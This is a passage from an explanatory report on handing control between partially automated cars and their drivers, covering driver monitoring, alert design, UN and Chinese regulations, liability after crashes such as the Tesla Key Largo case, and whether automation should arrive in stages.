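| The maker never hears of one in five of its own crashes | 1.25 times |
| All four together | 7.5 times |

Tesla's comparison could therefore produce a claim of "seven times safer" even if its system had no benefit. The letter's objections show that the comparison can't establish the size of any benefit, but a better comparison might still find one.

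NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2021, but these reports are incomplete because a company can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on a forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data didn't show whether an airbag had gone off.

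By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than 10. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, and the company listed that data as the source for 83 percent of its reports. Other makers also sell many Level 2 cars. In a study of nine carmakers that didn't include Tesla, 54 percent of cars from the 2023 model year had automated lane centring. The NTSB thinks differences between the systems may explain part of the gap, but that the database probably misses many crashes involving other makers' cars.

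Tesla's count is therefore poor evidence that its system is especially dangerous, just as a short list from another company is poor evidence that its system is safe. Even a complete list wouldn't be enough to calculate crash rates, because NHTSA's reporting rule doesn't require carmakers to say how many miles their customers drive with the automation on.

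## Can better warnings, monitoring and car behaviour make handoffs safe?

Less than half a minute before each of the two BlueCruise crashes, the car had alerted its driver to look at the road. Engineers have since proposed stricter monitoring, better alerts, shared steering, regular manual driving and automatic stopping. Each addresses a different way a handoff can go wrong.

### From gaze to alert

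A driver monitoring system uses images of the driver's face to determine when to warn her. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes, software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen or the footwell, and counts only the windscreen as attentive. According to the NTSB, the car shows a message and sounds a chime after the driver has looked elsewhere for 5 seconds. If she is looking at the instruments, the chime comes 3 seconds after the message. If she still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and then brakes.

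A brief glance at the road resets this timer, so a driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4 seconds never gets an alert, although she is looking away 80 percent of the time.

A running total would catch her. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, treats repeated short glances as one distraction. In Euro NCAP's *DSM Spot Testing Guidance*, the distraction ends only when the driver's attention returns for long enough to assess the situation fully. The October 2025 version of its protocol, as the NTSB summarises it, puts numbers on this:

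| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Counts as looking at the road | System must detect it |

The driver in the example would accumulate 10 seconds of looking away in 12.4 seconds. But she could still avoid an alert by repeatedly looking away for 2.9 seconds and then back at the road for 2, and so spend 59 percent of the time not watching it.

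The running total might not have caught the San Antonio driver in time either. A 2-second look at the road after his last alert would have restarted the count, leaving too little time for it to reach 10. An alert that continued until he had watched the road for 2 seconds would have been a better remedy in his case. The Honda was about 270 metres away when the last alert came, and it would have appeared to grow by a third while he looked.

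In the United States, the insurer-funded IIHS published its own test protocol in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, using a rectangular object as a stand-in for a phone. They also try to fool the check for hands on the wheel, for instance by attaching a weight to the wheel. Consumer Reports also rates these systems, and the NTSB notes that the two organisations have reached different verdicts on some of the same cars.

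Strict monitoring can fail if drivers hate it. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares how long a driver must look away before its system counts it as a long distraction. Testers also drive the car on the road, and Euro NCAP may withhold the score if drivers would find the system seriously unacceptable. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), by Seeing Machines, which sells monitoring systems, gives some idea of how often alerts would sound. It reports a long distraction every 1.1 hours of everyday driving and a bout of repeated short glances every 4.8 hours. About one alert an hour seems bearable, though people whose cars steer for them may look away more.

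Ford's camera system isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from the driver's steering, so it works only when she is steering by hand.

### Alerts for more than one sense

A driver looking down may miss an icon, and one wearing headphones may miss a chime. Combining signals covers these gaps. Liang and colleagues give average takeover times from an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019) that tried every combination:

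| Alert | Driver on the phone | Driver watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Sight and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Sight and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Two signals worked better than one, but adding the third brought no clear gain. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) describes another experiment in which all three together worked best. It also describes earlier research in which people found warnings that used more senses more urgent but also more annoying. In Yoon's experiment, the best and worst alerts differed by about half a second, while the times within each condition had a standard deviation of roughly a second. A better alert is useful, but it can't give a driver enough time if it comes only half a second before the car leaves its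 lane.

Pandey's own experiment used vibration to keep drivers informed before any emergency. People in a simulator played the game Fruit Ninja while the car drove itself, and some felt vibration patterns that stood for different road and traffic situations. These drivers answered more questions about the road correctly than the others and played the game just as well.

This is close to the commentary that Norman wanted from automation. But the drivers who felt the vibrations also looked up less often, presumably because they relied on the cues. That would be dangerous if the car failed to detect a stopped lorry, because it would send no cue. Pandey tested what people knew about the road, not how well they would take over.

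### More notice for a distracted driver

A fixed time budget gives the same notice to a driver watching the road and to one holding a phone. The adaptive budget that Liang and colleagues propose would not. Suppose a car at 120 km/h predicts a takeover time of 2 seconds for an alert driver and 4 for a distracted one, and adds the review's average buffer of 6 seconds:

| | Alert | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
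| Predicted takeover time | 2 s | 4 s |
| Time budget | 8 s | 10 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 267 m | 333 m |
| Time left to manoeuvre under a fixed 7-second budget | 5 s | 3 s |

One experiment in the review tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. By that standard, the fixed budget would be long enough for the alert driver but not for the distracted one. Liang and colleagues expect that drivers who respond more slowly will often also need a longer buffer, so even 10 seconds may be too short for the distracted driver.

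The car can give the extra notice only if it detects the problem early enough. A car that can recognise obstacles from 250 metres can give 10 seconds' notice at 90 km/h but not at 120 km/h, so one solution is for the car to slow down whenever its driver picks up her phone.

The prediction also has to be accurate. Liang and colleagues judge that sensors on the wheel and pedals, and data on the surrounding traffic, are well-tested ways to predict takeover time. Gaze is a strong predictor too, but poor light or a covered face can disrupt camera tracking, and wearable heart-rate monitors pick up a lot of noise.

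Monitoring the driver may not be enough to make handoffs safe. *When Context Dominates* reports a simulator experiment in which the type of hazard affected takeovers more than the driver's distraction did. Takeovers for a pedestrian took longer and varied more than those for a crashed car. To allow the right amount of time for a takeover, the car may therefore have to identify the type of hazard ahead, which is often difficult to do automatically.

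### Spotting a bad takeover as it happens

Some researchers try to predict trouble from a driver's first moments back in control. For *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues put 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. With 4 to 10 seconds' notice, they had to take over at 100 km/h before roadworks and move into a lane of slower traffic. Roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision.

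The researchers built a simulated driver that, like a human, misjudges distances, reacts late and is wary of things that loom up quickly. The software compares the last half-second of real driving with what the simulated driver would do under various settings of these traits. It gives more weight to the settings that fit best, runs the simulation 3 seconds ahead and flags any collision.

They tested it on 200 of the takeovers that ended in collisions, alongside two simpler methods:

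| Collisions flagged at least | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver with human limitations | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without them | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assuming constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

This is a large improvement, but every one of the 200 takeovers ended in a collision, so the test can't measure how often the software would raise a false alarm. Suppose 1 in 1,000 takeovers on real roads ended in a collision, and the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of the safe ones. In 10,000 takeovers, it would catch about 9 of the 10 collisions and raise about 500 false alarms. One or two seconds is also too little time to warn a driver who is already struggling, so the car would probably have to brake or steer by itself.

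### Two sets of hands on the wheel

Most automated steering holds the lane by itself until the driver turns the wheel hard enough to switch it off. Shared steering keeps working while the driver nudges the car within its lane. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that yield to a lighter touch. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect.

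Shared steering fits the evidence that drivers watch a car more closely when it needs help often. But carmakers would have to sell steering that feels less polished than their rivals', and it works only if the driver is holding the wheel. BlueCruise permits shared steering, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

Shared control can also soften the handoff itself. In a gradual transfer, the car blends its own steering with the driver's:

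steering angle = (1 − *a*) × car's angle + *a* × driver's angle,

where *a* rises from 0 to 1 over, say, five seconds. One second in, *a* is 0.2, so if the driver jerks the wheel by 20 degrees, she adds only 4 degrees to the steering. This could help with the violent swerves that researchers saw in the BMW simulator.

Blending the car's steering with the driver's is dangerous when the two disagree. If the car steers 10 degrees left around a wreck and the driver steers 10 degrees right, they cancel out halfway through the transfer and the car goes straight on. The driver also has to cope with steering that keeps changing, and the Stanford drivers needed several runs to get used to a single change. Blending is also impossible if the car's steering system has just failed.

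### The person drives and the machine steps in

Toyota's research institute has proposed reversing the roles. Under its "Guardian" approach, the person drives and the automation monitors, braking or steering when it detects a crash coming. Gill Pratt, who has led the institute, compares this to a fighter jet, whose computers carry out the pilot's intentions while keeping the aircraft within safe limits. Driving maintains the person's skills and keeps her attention on the traffic, while the automation does the monitoring, which it can do for hours without getting bored.

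In the example of the thousand hazards, the expected number of failures was 0.5 when the car drove and left the 10 hard hazards to a woman who was out of practice. If she drives and the same car corrects her mistakes on the 990 easy hazards, she stays in practice and the expected number falls to 0.1.

That comparison favours the Guardian by making two assumptions. The first is that the driver remains as careful as before, although she may come to rely on being rescued. The second is that the machine can correct her mistakes in every hazard it could handle when driving itself. Overriding a driver requires very strong evidence that she is wrong, because a needless swerve or hard stop can itself cause a crash. Automatic emergency braking, a simple system of this kind, did not act in either BlueCruise crash.

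Guardian systems can also stop working just when they are needed, as the A330's stall protection did on Air France 447. Still, there is better evidence for emergency braking than for partial automation. The Guardian's main disadvantage may be commercial, since people still have to drive.

### Driving by hand on purpose

Bainbridge suggested having plant operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A car could similarly return control to the driver on a quiet stretch of road about every half hour.

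In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested a similar idea in a flight simulation. People monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and missed many of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the display without automation for 10 minutes. When the automation came back on, they caught more of its failures than people who had relied on it throughout.

Manual spells would cost little in the example. If the woman drives a tenth of the distance by hand, she adds about 0.02 expected failures there and faces 9 hard handoffs instead of 10:

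| Her failure rate at handoffs | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| 5% (practice makes no difference) | 0.47 |
| 3% | 0.29 |
| 1.5% | 0.16 |

Driving entirely by hand gives 0.2, so practice has to cut her failure rate by more than half before the automation makes her safer. Routine motorway driving may not achieve that, because it exercises her steering and makes her watch the traffic but gives her no experience of swerving round a wreck. Each return of control for practice is also a handoff, and the Leeds experiment suggests that her steering would take a while to settle. The practice would therefore have to take place on straight, empty roads, where she has the least to learn.

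### When nobody responds

If the driver has fainted or fallen asleep, the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It has to determine that she isn't going to respond, then slow down, warn other traffic and find somewhere to stop. Ford's Level 2 system has a basic version. According to the NTSB, when the driver doesn't respond to any alert, the car brakes to 10 km/h if it detects lane markings and nothing ahead, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the markings.

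A car stopped on a motorway is itself a hazard. The road in San Antonio carries about 52,000 vehicles a day in three eastbound lanes, or an average of 12 a minute in each lane. If a car stood in one lane for ten minutes, about 120 drivers would have to notice and avoid it. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of a crash would be about 1.2 percent. If they were often tired or on their phones, and failed 1 time in 1,000, it would be about 11 percent.

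Some of those drivers may be using partial automation. A car that had stopped a minute earlier to protect its own driver would be the kind of stationary vehicle that BlueCruise's cruise control ignored at high speed. Crawling at 10 km/h might keep the car from counting as stationary, but traffic travelling at 120 km/h would still close on it at 110 km/h.

Pulling onto the hard shoulder is much safer, but the car has to change lanes to get there. Without help, it must detect fast traffic behind it, find a gap and check that the shoulder is clear. The San Antonio road had a wide shoulder, but the Philadelphia roadworks left little room.

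The manoeuvre also has to start. In San Antonio, Ford's system never reached the point of braking, because the driver's glances kept resetting it.

### Can a car tell in time that it will need help?

Better alerts and longer time budgets help only if the car detects early that it is about to reach its limits. A car that can do this may not need the driver. In the motorway example, the car recognises the blocked lane from 200 metres away at 90 km/h. It could brake gently to a stop in 104 metres, with 96 metres to spare. The woman's help would get the car past the crash, but the car could avoid hitting it without her. If the car can't recognise the wreck, it won't alert her.

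This argument doesn't apply to limits that the car can look up. The map may show an exit, the end of the mapped road or long-planned roadworks, so the car can give minutes of notice without sensing anything. The argument applies only partly to bad weather, because a car can detect that fog is blurring its camera's picture even if it can't see through the fog. A car may also detect a police officer in the road and slow down, even if it can't interpret her signals. In all these cases, detecting the limit is much easier than driving beyond it.

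A car can also warn the driver on weaker evidence than it needs to brake, because a needless chime does less harm than needless hard braking in fast traffic. Ford's collision warning can respond to a moving object that only the radar has detected, whereas its emergency braking needs the radar and camera together. But weak evidence brings false alarms. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle, and mistakes 1 in 100 of those signs and bridges for a stopped vehicle. Its driver would get ten false warnings for each real one, and might reasonably start to ignore all of them.

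The argument is strongest for hazards the car doesn't recognise, which include the most dangerous ones in the crash investigations. In Philadelphia, the Ford first registered the stopped Elantra less than half a second before impact. To give its driver 10 seconds' warning at the speed it was travelling, it would have had to recognise the Elantra from about 320 metres away. A car that could do that reliably could also have braked gently to a stop by itself in about 175 metres.

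## What do the rules require, and who answers when a handoff fails?

A car that can recognise a stopped vehicle in time to warn its driver can often brake for it too. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rule for Level 3 cars, requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may drive. The driver is there to handle other situations, such as motorway exits, bad weather and missing lane markings.

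### Ten seconds at Level 3

Regulation 157 applies to systems that drive on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what the car must do after issuing one:

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stop any film on its own screens, and keep driving |
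| 4 s at the latest | Step up the alert and add a warning the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Flash the hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Keep the system off until the driver restarts the car |

In most simulator experiments, the time budget ended at an obstacle. Under the regulation, the car must keep driving safely for at least 10 seconds while it waits for the driver, before it starts to stop. A driver who needs 12 seconds will find the car slowing down. After a severe fault, such as a brake failure, the car may begin to stop at once.

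For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if she never responds. A car travelling at 130 km/h that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking, so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, so the amount of notice she gets depends on how far ahead its sensors work.

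The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A car is therefore less likely to stop in a fast lane, though it may still do so if it can't reach a better place.

The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. If she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, it must issue a takeover request. It must also detect at least two signs every 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it detects fewer, it must warn her immediately and issue a takeover request after 15 seconds of warning.

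If the driver falls asleep just after the car has found its two signs, 30 seconds may pass before the warning, another 15 before the takeover request and 10 more before the car starts to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 kilometres. The delay may be harmless if the car is driving well, but if it reaches the limit of what it can handle in that time, it must manage without the driver.

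Some provisions cover what happens when the driver takes over. If she grips the wheel in response to a request, the system may switch off only after confirming that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. It may also weaken or block her steering if it detects that her input is about to cause a collision, which could prevent some of the violent swerves seen in simulators. Once the system is off, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering and controlling the speed, which might leave her unsure who is driving. It may, however, reduce its steering support gradually.

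But looking at the road is a weak test of readiness, because the drivers who hit the inflatable car on Volvo's test track were looking at it.

### Keeping the Level 2 driver engaged

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers Level 2 systems. Its introduction makes the same point as Endsley's automation conundrum: drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. Carmakers must therefore design the system "to ensure the driver remains engaged with the driving task". The car has to monitor both her hands and her gaze. If she looks away and doesn't look back, the latest times for its responses are:

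| Time since she looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Instruction to take over the steering, or both steering and speed |
| 18 s | The car starts to bring itself to a safe stop |

The original text also requires the car to prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with their hands off it, or after 10 seconds if the car can confirm that they are watching the road.

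Under the regulation, as in Ford's 2022 system, a driver who looks back at the road for only 0.2 seconds can count as attentive again. Carmakers must have some strategy for repeated short glances, but the regulation sets no limit like Euro NCAP's 10 seconds in 30. Whether a compliant car would have caught the San Antonio driver therefore depends on its maker's strategy. The regulation also acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

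The duty to inform drivers is clearer. Carmakers must explain in plain language what the system can and can't do, and must not mislead customers about its level of automation. They must also document any limit that the car can't detect and explain to the approval authority why the car is still safe. A similar American rule would probably have required Ford to tell owners that its cruise control didn't respond to stationary cars at driving speeds above 65 mph.

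Regulators have since relaxed the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. A first set of amendments lets systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip the request to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), a page on the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed another set. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road-safety group ETSC, these rules let the car overtake without asking the driver, who may take her hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

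Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring in the new draft but warned that the other changes might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. ETSC objects that the car takes over more of the task while the human stays "100% legally responsible". The evidence on keeping hands on the wheel only partly supports this objection. Holding the wheel did not prevent the test-track crashes, so dropping that requirement may not reduce attention much, but drivers with their hands in their laps take longer to start steering.

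### A global rule and a Chinese one

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions: a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, and a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to write into their own law.

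The binding version will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July, which gave them six months to object.

Carmakers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's account of the draft, the system must manage transitions between automated and manual control and have a safe fallback. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the draft also covers what the car does at the edge of its operating domain, including how it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop.

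The draft also requires safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as disabling the manual controls while the system drives. That would prevent accidental takeovers, but it would also stop a driver from intervening after spotting something the car has missed. Regulation 157, by contrast, generally lets the driver override the system at any time.

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026, due to apply from 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems except automated parking. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Carmakers must tell buyers about the system's limits and when their own role changes, and an outside laboratory will test each system by simulation, on a track and on the road. The standard starts at Level 3, so it does not cover the kind of assisted driving involved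 in the Xiaomi crash.

Both the global rules and the Chinese standard use an attentive human driver as the benchmark for the system's driving. But a car could meet that benchmark for an hour and then hand over to someone who has just woken up, so checks on the driver matter as much as the benchmark.

### Recommendations in the United States

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for public views on the global template to help the government settle its position. The NTSB also found no comprehensive federal guidelines for Level 2 systems.

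The NTSB investigates crashes but can't make rules. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems that use design to keep drivers engaged, reduce misuse and set maximum speeds that match what the whole system can do. Such a speed limit would address the weakness in Ford's cruise control.

It also asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The monitoring should add up short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alert the driver through more than one sense. This is stricter than Regulation 171 in some respects. Another recommendation would require cars to record whether the automation was on, what alerts it gave and which systems had faults.

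The board had made similar requests before. In 2017 it asked the department to define the data that investigators need from automated cars, and in 2020 it asked for driver monitoring to be required and for standards it must meet. In its March 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes, the board closed the 2017 request as "unacceptable action".

American regulators mainly act after a car is on sale. As Consumer Reports points out, they usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by investigating a defect or a breach of an existing standard. European authorities approve a system before it can be sold. Early approval can keep a bad design off the road, but the authority has to foresee how people will use the system. Investigating later lets regulators learn from real crashes, but they have to wait for those crashes to happen.

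### When does responsibility move to the maker?

Under Regulation 171, the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible even when the car starts a manoeuvre by itself. At Level 3, the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver", according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page. UN regulations govern the approval of vehicles, while each country's law determines who can be prosecuted or sued, though it would be odd to punish a person for driving that she was not doing.

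Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits the criminal liability of the "user-in-charge", the person who could take control of an authorised self-driving car. While the car drives itself, she commits no offence through the way it drives, so a court could not convict her for the car running a red light. The company behind the authorisation answers to the regulator for the car's driving instead.

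The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and staying sober. She loses her protection if the car signals her to take over and she has not done so within the time allowed. The Act gives no such protection in a Level 2 car, because only systems the government has authorised as self-driving qualify. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027.

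Suppose the woman on the motorway has 10 seconds to respond. If the car hits a cone after 5 seconds while still driving itself, she commits no offence. If she takes over after 4 seconds and clips another car 5 seconds later, she will generally be responsible for it as any driver would.

The law makes the driver responsible all at once, but she regains control gradually, as the drivers in the Leeds experiment did. A court can allow for this by asking what a careful driver could have done in the few seconds available. To do so, it needs a record of who was driving and when, because otherwise the driver and the manufacturer can each blame the other. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to store its interactions with the driver.

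### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

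One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers made mistakes, including shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had also put off repairs to a pipe that kept clogging. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error.

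In her account of Air France 447, she also notes that regulators approve an autopilot as working correctly if, among other things, it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. She argues that if it disconnects as designed and the pilot then fails, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the human can be said to have malfunctioned. The same could happen with a Level 2 car that ignores a stationary vehicle as its designers intended.

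Days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, the NTSB described the software's errors and reported that Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the car's backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and doesn't offer a theory of legal liability. Her cases can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. She gives one counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't see the fault, and the blame went to the machine. Air France 447 now fits her account less well, since an appeal court has convicted the airline and the manufacturer.

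Defenders of carmakers reply that a driver who ignores warnings had control and chose not to use it. This argument is strong in the case of the San Antonio driver, who had a clear view of the stopped Honda and an alert in time to brake. It is much weaker in the case of the Xiaomi driver, who responded almost as soon as the alarm sounded.

A carmaker can share the fault for a crash even when the driver wasn't paying attention. Carmakers know from decades of research that some people will stop watching a car that rarely needs them to intervene. A maker that relies on constant attention anyway, when better monitoring is available, has contributed to the crash. The driver can still be at fault too, because many drivers in the same cars do keep watching. If the law always excused inattentive drivers, people would have less reason to pay attention.

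### A jury divides the blame

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

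Tesla had argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. If the jury had accepted that, the case would have had little to do with a handoff.

The jury put the total losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third is $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

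Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury held the driver "primarily responsible" and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

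The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending in its last update, also from 9 July. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. This objection is stronger in the United States than it would be in Europe, where Regulation 171 specifies in advance what monitoring carmakers must fit. An American jury decides only after somebody has been hurt, and another jury might decide differently.

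The foundation's point about the driver is weaker, because the division of fault concerns who caused this crash, while punitive damages concern how the company behaved. A company can be a minor cause of one crash and still have behaved badly towards all its customers. Whether Tesla did so depends on the evidence and Florida law.

The verdict is a partial counterexample to Elish's claim. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, the person nearest the crash, but he had looked away from the road at speed, and the jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible. But this is only one verdict, and it came more than six years after the crash.

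Dividing the blame can also weaken a carmaker's reason to improve its product. Suppose that better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $100 million and prevent two crashes with losses of $129 million each, or $258 million in total. A carmaker that pays for only a third of those losses would save about $85 million, so it would lose money by fitting the system. Punitive damages can close that gap, though $200 million for one crash may be far more than needed. The right amount depends partly on how many similar crashes never reach a court, which is hard to estimate when carmakers don't hear of all of them.

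## Should self-driving arrive in stages, and can the shared stages be skipped?

Better alerts, stricter rules and awards of damages all leave the driving split between a car and a person. A company can avoid the split by offering the public only cars that need no driver. Google chose this course in 2015, but most carmakers did not.

### Two meanings of "in stages"

Staged autonomy can mean giving the car a growing share of the driving while a person supervises or stands by. The car might start by keeping its lane on motorways, then take on junctions and city streets, until nobody has to watch it. Staged autonomy can also mean having the car do all the driving from the start, but only in a limited set of places and conditions that expands over time.

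Tesla has mostly shared the task between driver and car, with a supervised system that *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level* (Albergotti, 2025) describes as able to navigate in any location. Waymo has expanded its domain, opening its driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). In Phoenix its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In May 2026 Waymo narrowed its domain by pausing its motorway service in several cities to fix problems around roadworks, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report.

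In the example of the thousand hazards, suppose that a fifth of the woman's hazards, easy and hard alike, occur where a driverless car can operate, and that the car fails at them one-fifth as often as she would. She drives by hand everywhere else.

| Arrangement | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| She drives everywhere | 0.20 |
| The car handles the 990 easy hazards, and she stays sharp for the 10 hard ones | 0.10 |
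| The car handles the 990 easy hazards, and she is out of practice | 0.50 |
| A driverless car handles a fifth of all hazards, and she drives the rest | 0.17 |

Sharing the task produces both the best result and the worst. The driverless car brings a small gain that doesn't depend on the driver's alertness. To match the best result, its domain would have to cover about 62 percent of the hazards she faces, which might take many years. So the better path depends on how much worse drivers get when they share the task and how quickly a driverless car's domain can grow.

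### The case for sharing the task first

The main argument for stages is that people are dying on the roads now, and a car that shares the driving can help on most roads before engineers have solved every problem. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that modelled a similar choice. In the model, deploying self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

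RAND's reasoning applies to any system that is already safer than the driving it replaces. It is unclear whether Level 2 qualifies, because the IIHS comparison of similar cars found no lower crash rate with partial automation. The well-supported early gains come from automatic emergency braking, where the person drives and the system intervenes when needed, as in Toyota's Guardian. Carmakers can sell emergency braking without asking drivers to supervise an automated system.

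A second reason is data. Customers meet situations that a test fleet would take years to come across, and each time a driver takes over, the recording may show something the car did badly. Ford's customers have driven a billion miles with BlueCruise on, nearly four times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. But Ford got only limited data from those miles because it bought much of BlueCruise from suppliers, and it trained the system's successor mainly on a test fleet, according to AutoSpies' *Ford Puts Hands-Free Highway Driving On Every $28,350 Fathom Pickup*. Ford designed the new system partly to fix this. Even then, if a driver should have taken over but didn't, the data may not show it unless the car crashes.

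Partial automation also brings in money early. BlueCruise costs $495 a year, and General Motors has equipped a million vehicles with its equivalent, Super Cruise, according to Observer's *Mary Barra Pushes GM into A.I. and Autonomous Driving* (2026). A company that waits for full automation has to pay for years of testing before it sells any rides.

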